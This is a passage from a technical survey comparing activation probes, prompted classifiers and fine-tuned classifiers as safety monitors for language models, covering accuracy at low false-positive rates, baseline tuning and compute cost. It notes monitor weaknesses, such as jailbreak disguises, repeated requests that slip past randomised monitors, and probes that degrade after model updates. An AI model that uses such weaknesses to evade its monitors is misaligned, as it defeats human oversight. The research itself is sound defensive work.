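Chegini and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. After the model finished reasoning, they added the beginning of an answer and read the probabilities of the two possible labels. Reasoning generally improved accuracy but lowered the TPR at 1% FPR. The TPR fell from 40.0% to 13.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, and from 30.6% to 16.8% for QwQ-32B, which was not fine-tuned.

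The reason seems to be that reasoning makes models extremely confident, even when they are wrong. The researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Errors like this give harmless texts some of the highest scores, so the operator has to set a very high threshold to exclude them.

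The pattern has exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's TPR at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%. On the other document-based datasets, the average also matched or beat the better of the two, so it is worth trying when compute allows.

Two comparisons from 2026 provide little evidence about how well newer reasoning models would do. Kramár and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to the minimum of 128 tokens, though the model often used more. Oldfield and colleagues turned reasoning off, so the low AUROCs they got by asking the model directly may understate what prompting can do. Chegini and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not become overconfident in the same way.

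### Recognising a weak baseline

Several common faults leave traces in the results, which a reader can look for before accepting that a probe has won.

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One untuned prompt | Errors cluster where the labelling rules differ from ordinary usage, and rewording the prompt changes the score a lot | Add the labelling rules and compare prompts on development data |
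| No reasoning | The model misses cases that take several steps to recognise, such as a harmful request spread over many messages | Test with reasoning, without it, and with the two scores averaged |
| Refusals or blocked requests counted as misses | Missing answers cluster among the most harmful texts, and the TPR stops rising until the threshold flags nearly everything | Report how many answers are missing and count them separately |
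| Coarse scores | Many texts share a score, and the TPR at 1% FPR is far lower than the AUROC would suggest | Use token probabilities or average several answers |

A model may decline to discuss a harmful text, or the company that serves it may block the request. Software that searches the reply for "Yes" will then record a "No", an error that is easy to overlook. Suppose a filter blocks 15 of 100 harmful conversations, and the model flags 80 of the remaining 85. The TPR is 80% if the blocked conversations count as misses, 94% if the researcher leaves them out, and 95% if they count as flags. An operator could reasonably treat a block as a flag, but would then have to count every blocked harmless conversation as a false alarm.

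Kramár and colleagues ran into a similar problem while searching for jailbreaks. Their measure counted a missing response as a success for the attacker, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers. They fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

Reading the logits avoids most of these problems, since a model computes them whether or not it would have refused. But if "Yes" and "No" both have tiny probabilities because the model was about to output an apology, the difference between them may not mean much, so it is worth checking that the two probabilities add up to nearly 1.

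### Prompted probing

Prompted probing, which trains a probe on the activations at the end of the question, is closely related to the prompted classifier. The last layer of a language model has a fixed vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and computes the token's logit by multiplying u with the final activations. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the two methods are

prompted classifier: (u(Yes) − u(No)) · h_final

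prompted probe: w · h + b, where training chooses w and b

Here h_final is the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt, and h is the activation at the same token in the layer the probe uses. The prompted classifier is therefore a kind of linear probe, but its weights come from the model's vocabulary instead of labels.

Prompted probing is therefore the natural middle case, since it uses the same question as the prompted classifier and the same training method as the ordinary probe. If it beats the prompted classifier, the labels have helped, and if it beats the ordinary probe, the question has helped. Fine-tuning also changes the activations. Prompted probing loses the main efficiency advantage of an ordinary probe, because the model has to process the question as well.

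### The study by Tillman and Mossing

Tillman and Mossing compared these methods on a version of GPT-4o. They used three sources of data:

- 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for types of restricted content, from which the study used the labels for harassment and violence. The test set had 149 positives and 373 negatives for harassment, and 222 and 300 for violence.
- 10,000 answers by the model to questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. They tested on 1,013 positives and 1,017 negatives, with no question in both the training and test sets.
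- About 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The test set had 871 positive and 835 negative reviews.

The prompted baseline used the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The probes read the final token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. The researchers also trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each activation vector into a much longer one with only a few non-zero entries.

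They then plotted AUROC against the number of positive training examples. The prompted baseline is a flat line on these plots because it uses no training examples. Prompted probing was generally the most data-efficient method, and its lead over ordinary probing was largest with few positives. With enough training data, all three kinds of probe could outperform the prompted baseline. Their advantage was especially large on SimpleQA, where the task was to tell whether the model's own answer was correct.

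Prompted probes also performed fairly well under distribution shift. The researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, then did the same with multi-turn conversations and other passages. When performance on familiar data was equal, prompted probes matched or outperformed ordinary probes on the new data in all four comparisons. The autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary ones in two.

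Tillman and Mossing found that adding labelled examples to the prompt did not help. They tried 1 to 32 randomly chosen examples, and performance on harassment and violence tended to fall as they added more. The examples for those two categories were often hundreds of tokens long, so the model may have handled the long prompts poorly, and the examples may also have contained little it could use. Tillman and Mossing note that better prompts or other data might change the result.

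They also tested whether the model's answer contained anything that the prompted probe had missed. They trained a prompted probe, froze it, and trained a second classifier on the probe's score and the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The combination performed about as well as the better of the two alone. This is not very surprising, since the model computes its answer from later activations of the same token that the probe reads. The experiment didn't test whether an ordinary probe would add something to a different model's judgement of the text.

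Tillman and Mossing say that prompted probing improves on both prompting and ordinary probing, but they acknowledge in the paper that they had no fine-tuned baseline. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks. That comparison is informal, and the smaller model had more labels, but it suggests that prompted probing may not be the best option for someone who can fine-tune.

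The study's prompted baseline was probably too weak. Little effort went into the prompts, which simply named the category, and the study neither used a reasoning model nor let GPT-4o reason before answering. The results are therefore good evidence that a question helps a probe when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence that probes can beat a well-built prompted classifier.

### Concept detection in AxBench

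Wu and colleagues compared prompting with probes on a much wider range of properties. They used 500 concepts for each of four settings, two layers in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some of the negative test examples used a related word in a different sense, such as a passage about a river bank for a concept about finance.

The prompted baseline was GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a short explanation and then rated the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. Its mean AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.940 for linear probes. The best method, at 0.942, used the difference between the average activations on positive and negative examples. The linear probes' lead over GPT-4o-mini came from the smaller Gemma model. In the two settings with the 9B model, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than the probes (0.940 vs. 0.933 and 0.943 vs. 0.942).

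The gap was much larger when positives were rare. The researchers added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that about 1% of the examples were positive, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the TPR and precision (the share of flags that are correct). The probes' F1 fell from about 0.91 to 0.68–0.73, depending on the setting, and the judge's fell from 0.85–0.89 to 0.44–0.50.

The three-point scale is a plausible cause, although the researchers don't discuss it. If the judge gives 1% of the negatives the top rating, about half of the flags at that rating will be wrong even if it catches every positive, and the threshold can't be raised any further. A score based on token probabilities might have closed part of the gap.

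The probes also learned from labels that the judge didn't have, and some of what they learned may have had little to do with the concepts. A classifier trained on the same labels using only word counts had an AUROC of 0.914. When positives were rare, its F1 was between 0.52 and 0.56, higher than the judge's in every setting. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained classifier could gain accuracy by telling GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. The prompted judge had no examples to learn this shortcut from.

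## Building a strong fine-tuned baseline

To fine-tune a language model as a classifier, a researcher must decide how much of the model to train, which weights to start from, what learning rate to use and when to stop training. Any one bad choice can lower the baseline's score enough to make a mediocre probe look good.

### From a probe to full fine-tuning

A linear probe and a fully fine-tuned model are the two ends of a range. In between, a researcher can retrain the policy's last layer and leave the rest frozen, or use LoRA with a classification head. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA computes

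W′ = W + (α / r) · B A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes A and B but not W. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the update. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in W.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, fine-tuned models of many sizes to sort patents into categories. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, shows how the methods differ:

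| Method | Trained parameters | Layers whose activations can change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 3,000 | None |
| Retrained last layer | About 100 million | The last one |
| LoRA (rank 8) with a head | 12.2 million | All |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.2 billion | All |

LoRA trains fewer parameters than retraining a layer does, but it can change activations throughout the network, so the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what a method can learn.

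LoRA is usually the practical choice for a large policy. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning typically needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, because the hardware must also store gradients and other training values for every weight.

Training more parameters doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Yousefiramandi and Cooney took a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had converted into a text encoder, and trained a linear head on it with and without LoRA. On a collection of patents sorted into five categories, F1 was 0.865 with the head alone and 0.848 with LoRA. On a second collection, where a patent could belong to several of 14 categories, F1 was 0.833 with the head alone and 0.871 with LoRA. Each figure is the best of four runs, and neither gap is large compared with the variation between runs in this study.

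### A new head or a label word

One way to train the classifier is to replace the model's final layer with a new linear head, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The head can be tiny. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), the one for Qwen3-0.6B has just 1,024 parameters. If y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), with p = σ( w · h + b )

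The alternative is to keep the original final layer and train the model to complete a classification prompt with the right label word:

loss = −log P(correct label word | prompt)

The score is then the difference between the logits of the two label words, as for a prompted classifier. Before the first training step, this model is the same as the prompted classifier, while a new head usually starts from random weights. This should give label-word training an advantage when labels are scarce, if the prompt is good.

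With more labels, neither approach seems clearly better. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared a leading model of each kind on both patent collections and found no significant difference. Within a single model, the better approach varied. On the five-category patents, label-word training gave Mistral-7B an F1 of 0.853, compared with 0.826 for its better head. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.770 with label words and 0.847 with its better head. The label-word runs also used a higher LoRA rank, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the approach. Researchers should try both on development data if they have the resources.

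The label format can matter a lot. On the five-category patents, Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.753 when its answer had to begin with a category letter and 0.850 when it had to be a JSON list. On the other collection, the gap was more than 0.5, largely because software could not parse many of the answers and counted them as wrong. A monitor that reads the logits of two label words avoids the parsing problem.

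A head is convenient for scoring a response while the policy is still writing it, since it can give a score after every token. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's output classifier to predict the label of the complete response at every token. Early in training, the loss used each token's own score. It then shifted gradually towards the highest score so far in the response, because an operator who stops a response at one token can't undo that decision later. A loss like this might have helped the fine-tuned model that did badly on partial responses in the test by Guan and colleagues.

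### Choosing the starting weights

The policy is the natural model to fine-tune first, since a fine-tuned copy could in principle reproduce any probe on the policy's activations. If the policy is too large to train, the next best option is a smaller model from the same family.

A company's rules can prevent researchers from fine-tuning a strong baseline. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the same data as its linear probe, but OpenAI's moderation policy did not allow customers to fine-tune its models into safety monitors. The paper did fine-tune ModernBERT, but this text encoder is much smaller and therefore a weak substitute.

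The researcher also has to choose whether to start from base weights (from a model trained only to predict text) or post-trained weights (from a model trained further to act as an assistant). The better choice can depend on the training target. On the five-category patents, Llama-3.2-1B with a new head scored 0.82 to 0.85 from base weights and 0.60 from post-trained weights. When the model was trained to output label words, post-trained weights did slightly better than base weights (0.800 vs. 0.770). A researcher who retrains the last layer has to use the deployed policy's weights, because that layer has to work with the policy's activations.

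Operators normally train a copy or branch of the policy and leave the deployed model unchanged. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons. Training the policy to classify could harm its performance on its main task, make it harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. With a separate classifier, an operator who discovers a new jailbreak can retrain the classifier without retesting the policy.

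A classifier that branches off the policy just before the last layer avoids a second run through most of the network. The policy processes the conversation once, and its activations go both to the original last layer, which helps generate the answer, and to a retrained copy of that layer, which classifies the conversation. With LoRA, a server can keep many sets of adapters in memory alongside the original weights, but a classifier with its own adapters has to process the conversation separately. Merging the adapters into the policy would avoid that extra pass, but it would change the policy's answers unless the training loss penalised such changes.

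### Learning rate, stopping and repeated runs

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the best value depends on how much of the model is being trained. Cunningham and colleagues used a simple rule for retraining the last k of a model's N layers:

learning rate = N / k × (learning rate for the whole model)

Fine-tuning the last eight layers of an 80-layer model would use ten times the normal learning rate, and fine-tuning only the last layer would use 80 times. In early experiments on smaller datasets, this rule gave a learning rate close to the one with the best test performance. The choice of rate mattered less with small batches, so the researchers used batches of 32 examples.

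Yousefiramandi and Cooney used the same learning rate for all their models, and some of the larger ones did surprisingly badly. With a new head and rank-8 LoRA, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.77 on the five-category patent task, below the 0.82 of Llama-3.2-1B. At rank 16 they rose to 0.83 and 0.85. The larger models may have needed more trained parameters, or smaller updates may have helped, since the researchers kept α at 16 and doubling the rank therefore halved α / r in the standard formula. Tuning the learning rate separately at each rank would distinguish the two explanations.

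Training for too long can cause overfitting, and stopping too soon fails to make full use of the labels. Researchers usually handle this with early stopping, which means checking the validation score at regular intervals and ending training once it has failed to improve a set number of times. For their models with new heads, Yousefiramandi and Cooney allowed up to 20 passes through the data and stopped after two without improvement. Cunningham and colleagues made one pass. Either rule can be fair if the researcher chooses it before looking at the test results.

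One training run is not enough, because fine-tuning can fail by chance. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained Llama-3.2-3B four times on each patent collection, changing only the random seed. One run failed on the five-category collection, and three failed on the second collection. Successful runs could also differ widely. In two separate runs with the same settings, the model scored 0.785 and 0.858 on the second collection.

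Yousefiramandi and Cooney left the failed runs out of their averages and recommend that others do the same. This makes sense for an operator, who would never deploy a failed model, but the operator would have to spot the failure on development data, whereas they defined it by the test score. The probe and the baseline should also get similar chances to succeed. Comparing the best of 100 random starts for a probe, as used by Kramár and colleagues, with a single fine-tuning run would be unfair. Where 100 fine-tuning runs would take too much compute, a researcher can try several seeds and data orders, choose among them on development data, and report the spread.

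### Anthropic's comparison on bioweapons prompts

Cunningham and colleagues tested most of the range of methods, from linear probes to a fully fine-tuned policy, and used the same labels for every trained method. The classifiers had to detect prompts that ask for information about building biological weapons, and they received only the prompt as input. The policy was the largest model in a family related to Claude 3 Sonnet.

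The training set held about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models generated the prompts, following written rules about what to permit and what to restrict. The researchers then disguised many of them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages.

The harmful test prompts came from two sources. About 4,000 were disguised questions about dangerous biology, some using types of disguise absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier system, and each had drawn a harmful response from that system's policy model. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, so false-positive rates were probably much higher than on ordinary traffic.

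The researchers compared these monitors:

- Four smaller models from the same family, fully fine-tuned, which cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the policy.
- The policy itself, fully fine-tuned.
- The policy with only its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers retrained.
- Three linear probes on the policy's activations.
- The policy with a classification question added to the prompt and no further training.

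The fine-tuned models all learned to complete this same question with "harmful" or "not".

The three probes differed in how they combined tokens. The mean probe used mean pooling, and the suffix probe was a form of prompted probing. The moving-average probe trained in the same way as the mean probe, but at test time it gave every token t a score s_t and computed

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1), with m_0 = 0

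The prompt's final score was the highest m_t. If one token scores 1 and the rest score 0, the final score is 0.5. With four consecutive tokens scoring 1, it is 0.94, so a short harmful passage can stand out even in a long prompt.

The policy with one retrained layer had a log-space AUROC close to that of the fully fine-tuned policy and slightly above that of the 25% classifier. The suffix and moving-average probes performed about equally, between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The mean probe did worse than even the 0.6% classifier. The mean and moving-average probes were trained the same way, so the large gap between them came from how they combined tokens at test time. The researchers also plotted results for the prompted policy, but it was not a well-tuned baseline because they tried only one wording of the question.

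Most of the gain over a linear probe came from retraining a single layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on this, because any difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between three data orders. Performance also stayed slightly below that of the fully fine-tuned policy, which beat every probe on these attacks. This is good evidence for using fine-tuning as a baseline when labels are plentiful, but nobody designed attacks against these particular monitors, and the ranking could change if someone did.

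Validation loss did not predict these results. The researchers measured it on the last 100 training batches, which the models had not seen because they made only one pass through the data. Partly retrained policies had much higher losses than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. The researchers suggest that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained policies generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

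This is a problem for anyone who chooses a baseline by validation loss, which would have favoured the wrong models in this study. A better validation set would include some of the distribution shift the operator expects in deployment. With data like Anthropic's, a researcher could keep several kinds of disguise out of training and use them only to choose between models.

The smaller classifiers may also have been weaker than necessary. Anthropic had originally trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, but a company that wanted a small monitor could train it for much longer or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The finding that a probe matches a classifier using 2% as much compute as the policy may therefore overstate the probe's relative performance.

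### Signs of a badly tuned baseline

A larger fine-tuned model that loses to a smaller one may be poorly tuned, especially if both come from the same family. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series with fixed settings, robustness to jailbreaks rose consistently with size. If a comparison shows the opposite, the researcher should search again over learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank for the larger model. In the high-stakes study, the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B lost to Llama-3.1-8B, but this is weaker evidence of poor tuning because the two models come from different families.

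If the fine-tuned model has a higher training loss than the probe, its training has probably failed. As a quick check, the researcher can freeze everything except the head, and make the head read the same layer and pool tokens the same way as the probe. This should reproduce the probe's result. The researcher can then unfreeze the rest and watch the training loss. If it rises and stays high, the learning rate is probably too high. If it falls but performance on unfamiliar data gets worse, the model is overfitting, and fewer steps or fewer trained layers may help.

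With label-word training, the model should match the prompted classifier before the first update. If it doesn't, the prompt's format or the code that reads the logits is probably wrong. If it matches at first but ends up worse than the prompted classifier on data like its training set, the training has gone wrong.

A score near chance is also suspicious when similar models do well. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, Llama-3.2-1B with a new head had an F1 of 0.24 at rank 8 and 0.92 at rank 16. Counting how often the model predicts each category can show whether it gives nearly the same answer every time. Repeating the run with other seeds shows whether the failure came from an unlucky seed or a bad setting.

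### More trained parameters or a better idea

A fine-tuned baseline can also help explain why a more elaborate method beats a linear probe. For example, short-circuiting uses LoRA to train a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal computation. It can prevent harmful answers more reliably than a linear probe can detect them. That might be because disrupting the computation helps, or just because LoRA trains many more parameters than a linear probe.

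To separate the two explanations, a researcher can add the same adapters to the same layers, attach a linear classification head and train on the same data. The researcher keeps any part of the original loss that preserves normal behaviour, but replaces the part that disrupts harmful computation with a classification loss. If this classifier does as well as short-circuiting, the extra parameters probably explain the gain. If short-circuiting still does better when both are tuned equally, more of the gain comes from the idea of disrupting harmful computation.

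Tuning matters because adapters can easily overfit. Even a linear probe may fit the training set almost perfectly, which leaves an adapter little more to learn from it than accidental features of the examples. A poorly tuned adapter could do worse than the linear probe and make extra parameters look useless.

### Training on a neighbouring task

An operator who has few labels for a new task may have thousands for a similar one. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether labels from a similar task can help a fine-tuned classifier. They trained Qwen3 models with LoRA to answer "1" or "0" to a classification question, then gave them new questions about other data.

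The main test used transcripts of AI agents doing programming tasks, and the model had to detect dangerous actions that nobody had requested. Training on conversations labelled for cyberattacks gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts directly. When the two were combined, adding cyberattack examples still helped even when they outnumbered the agent transcripts by 14 to 1. So when a task has few labels and the operator has labels for a related one, both the fine-tuned baseline and the probe should be trained on those too.

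Fine-tuning can also transfer in unwanted ways. Martin and Roger found that a model trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, even though the question was only about cyberattacks. When they kept the same kind of conversation but asked whether the user was French, the model sometimes still answered the cyberattack question. Training it afterwards on general instruction-following data largely fixed both problems, with only a small loss in performance on the original task.

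*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found less encouraging transfer with Qwen3-4B. Training on safety and permission violations in code reduced the share of missed violations on the matching test set from 59% to zero, with a 3% false-alarm rate. Training on sycophancy and bias also produced few misses in almost every category, but only because the model flagged so much, with false-alarm rates of 64% to 93%. Looking only at the misses would therefore make the training appear to transfer well. A higher threshold might remove some of these false alarms, so it is worth comparing the models' continuous scores before concluding that transfer has failed.

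## Counting what each monitor costs

A probe that catches fewer cases than a fine-tuned model may still be the better choice if it uses much less compute. Researchers usually measure compute by counting the arithmetic operations each monitor needs per token of text.

### Operations per token

For each token, a language model multiplies each of its parameters by some number and adds the result to a sum. This gives a simple rule:

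operations per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

By this rule, a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on activation vectors of length 8,192 has 8,192 weights, so it needs about 16,000 operations, a million times fewer. The policy in the high-stakes study, Llama-3.3-70B, needs 140 billion.

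More elaborate probes still need little compute. The best ones Kramár and colleagues built start by passing the activations through two layers of width 100. On a vector of length 8,192, this would take about 1.7 million operations per token, roughly a ten-thousandth of what an 8B classifier needs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma-3-27B would need 377,000 operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues list more layers and longer vectors for the same model, which would give about 667,000. Both figures are far below the 8 billion for a 4B classifier.

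The rule leaves out part of the cost of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For Llama-3.1-8B and a text of T tokens, McKenzie and colleagues give the fuller estimate

total operations ≈ 16,000,000,000 × T + 262,144 × T²

The second term adds only 7% at 4,000 tokens, the length of the longest texts in their data, but it doubles the total at about 61,000 tokens. The simple rule therefore underestimates the compute a language model uses on long documents. A probe's compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Even an attention probe doesn't have to go back over earlier tokens, because it can keep running totals of the weights and the weighted scores, and divide the second by the first whenever it needs a result.

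### When the activations are not free

The million-fold saving in compute assumes that the policy has already computed the activations and that the operator can read them. A company that serves its own model can usually arrange both, but a customer who gets only text through another company's interface can't run a probe on that model.

An operator who wants to search last month's conversations has a similar problem if nobody saved the activations. The policy has to process every conversation again, which takes 140 billion operations per token for Llama-3.3-70B. Stopping at layer 31 of 80, where McKenzie and colleagues placed their probes, would reduce this to about 54 billion, but the probe would still take more than three times as much compute as an 8B classifier for this search.

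### Which computation a monitor can reuse

As a model processes a conversation, each layer computes numbers called keys and values for every token, and later tokens use them in attention. The server normally keeps them in a cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new token. A monitor that can use this cache avoids most of the computation.

If the policy's key-value cache is still available, appending a question to the context requires processing only the added tokens. A fully fine-tuned copy of the policy can't use that cache because its weights differ in every layer, so it has to process the whole context itself. A classifier that branches off at a late layer repeats only the layers after the branch.

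The table applies these rules to a 1,000-token conversation with Llama-3.3-70B and a 50-token question. It leaves out the longer attention step. 100% is the compute the policy uses to process the conversation once.

| Monitor | What it has to process | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum per token | 0.00001% |
| Retrained last layer, without a question | 1,000 tokens, 1 layer of 80 | 1.25% |
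| Question appended to the policy's context | 50 tokens, all layers | 5% |
| Retrained last eight layers, without a question | 1,000 tokens, 8 layers of 80 | 10% |
| Separate 8B classifier | 1,000 tokens, a smaller model | 11% |
| Fully fine-tuned copy of the policy | 1,000 tokens, all layers | 100% |
| Prompted policy, transcript rewritten | 1,050 tokens, all layers | 105% |

So the compute figure for a prompted policy can be 5% or 105%, depending on how the operator writes the prompt. The keys and values of a token depend on all the tokens before it, so the cache can't be reused if the operator rewrites the transcript into a new template or puts the question before the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues counted the full compute for their prompted 70B model because its template differed from the original conversation. They note that asking at the end would take less compute, but they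 don't know how much it would affect performance.

Appending a question can take less compute than running a much smaller model. With these two models, it takes less than the 8B classifier once the conversation is about nine times as long as the question.

The differences grow when an operator monitors many categories at once. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing compare the cost of two templates for N categories, beyond the cost of generating the conversation:

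category named before and after the text: N × (whole transcript with its question)

category named only after the text: (whole transcript once) + N × (question)

For ten categories, with the same conversation and 50-token questions, the first template requires the model to process 10,500 tokens and the second 1,500. Leaving the conversation in its original format would reduce the total to the 500 tokens in the questions. Ten linear probes need only ten weighted sums per token. A fine-tuned classifier with an output for each category can also score all ten in one pass, so counting it as ten separate models would overstate its compute.

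### Anthropic's cost table

In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues assigned the following costs to their monitors, as a share of the policy's:

| Monitor | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Mean or moving-average probe | 0.1%* |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* |
| Separate classifiers, from smallest to largest | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% |

The starred values are illustrative, because the real ones depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The 0.1% for a linear probe is thousands of times higher than an operation count would give for a 70B model. The ranking is the same either way, since the probe uses less compute than even the smallest classifier. But the 20-fold ratio between 2% and 0.1% is not a reliable estimate of how much less compute the probe uses than the classifier it matched.

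The suffix probe's relative overhead depends on the length of the prompts. Anthropic's question is about 95 words long, or perhaps 120 tokens, so an overhead of 3% implies prompts of about 4,000 tokens. On 400-token prompts, it would add about 30%. The retrained layer also needed this question, which probably explains why it takes more computation than the suffix probe.

Overhead percentages from different papers may have different denominators. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a relative overhead of 3.5% for its final system, as a share of the compute used by Anthropic's previous classifiers. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic put the overhead of its original classifiers at 23.7% of the compute used to run the policy, and that of the newer design at roughly 1%. The figures roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

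### Costs that operation counts leave out

Operation counts are a poor guide to latency, the delay a monitor adds before the user sees an answer. When the monitor checks only the prompt, an ordinary probe adds almost no delay. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a suffix probe or retrained layer may add some, because the policy has to process the question. A small separate classifier uses more compute than a probe, but it can run alongside the policy and need not delay the first word. When the monitor checks the answer as the policy writes it, a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its network, while a probe can score each token as it appears.

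*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares the measured speed and memory use of probes on a serving model with those of pipelines that run a separate safety model first. Even the slowest probe was more than twice as fast, end to end, as the pipeline with the smallest safety model (780 million parameters). The probes needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of memory in total, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 GB for the pipelines. The speedup is far below a million-fold because users wait for the serving model in both cases. Running the safety model in parallel would reduce the difference in speed, but both models would still take up memory.

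An operator can also avoid delays by running a monitor after sending the answer. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes does this with its reasoning monitor. The monitor can then help the operator decide whether to ban a user, but it can't stop the answer.

Storage matters mainly for training. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces about 16 KB of activations per token, or 8 MB for a 500-token conversation. A million such conversations would take about 8 TB, and saving all 80 layers would take about 650 TB. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB for less than $10 a month. A deployed probe can discard the activations as soon as it has used them, and a moving-average probe needs to store only one number between tokens.

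Kramár and colleagues found that adding long texts to the training data raised the cost of training an attention probe 22-fold, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. They avoided most of this increase by designing probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

On short texts, training a probe may not save much time compared with fine-tuning. In the high-stakes study, training a probe took up to two hours on one A100 accelerator, once the activations were available. Fine-tuning the 8B model took about two hours on one H100, a faster accelerator. The researchers spent about $7,000 on computing, including failed experiments and debugging. The fine-tuned baselines cost more to debug than the other methods.

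Labelling data can cost more than training a probe or fine-tuning a classifier. If an expert needed two minutes for each of the 2,610 moderation passages in Tillman and Mossing's study, labelling them for one category would take 87 hours. Probes and fine-tuned classifiers both need these labels, so the expense is a disadvantage for the probe only when it is compared with a prompted model.

Probes need maintenance that text classifiers largely avoid, because updating the monitored model also changes its activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, mostly left the probes' performance intact, but fine-tuning the model often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which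 requires no labels, repaired every case that needed it.

The operator also has to check the threshold, since a shift in the probe's scores can change its false-positive rate. This rate may stay within a set limit even when accuracy falls. Das and Fioretto found that probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers of its instruction-tuned version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested the same change of model, and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold stayed within the paper's twofold limit.

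Retraining a probe takes little compute. Passing 8,000 labelled messages through the new policy takes less than 1% of the compute needed to serve a million conversations of similar length. Most of the work is probably in retesting the probe before each release. A text classifier can stay in place, though it also needs to be checked if the new policy writes differently.

### Reading a cost-performance plot

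A cost-performance plot shows each monitor as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The cost axis is usually logarithmic so that a probe and a large language model fit on the same plot. If one monitor costs less and performs better than another, there is no reason to use the other, judging by these two measures alone. The monitors that remain after removing every one that is beaten in this way form the Pareto frontier, along which better performance always costs more.

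In Kramár and colleagues' results, the selected probe was both cheaper and better than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than the probe (2.04% vs. 2.64%) but cost more than 10,000 times as much, so an operator has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost.

The two can also be combined into a baseline for monitors whose cost falls between theirs. An operator could send a random half of the conversations to Flash and the rest to the probe. This would cost half as much as Flash alone and have an expected error of 2.34%, so any monitor at that price should have a lower error. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit random choices by repeating a request until it gets past the monitor.

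The ranking depends on how errors are weighted. When Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, instead of ten times, the probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe was now both cheaper and better than either model. This was partly because they chose a new threshold for the probe, while the Gemini models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same. The error bars were wide, and most overlapped.

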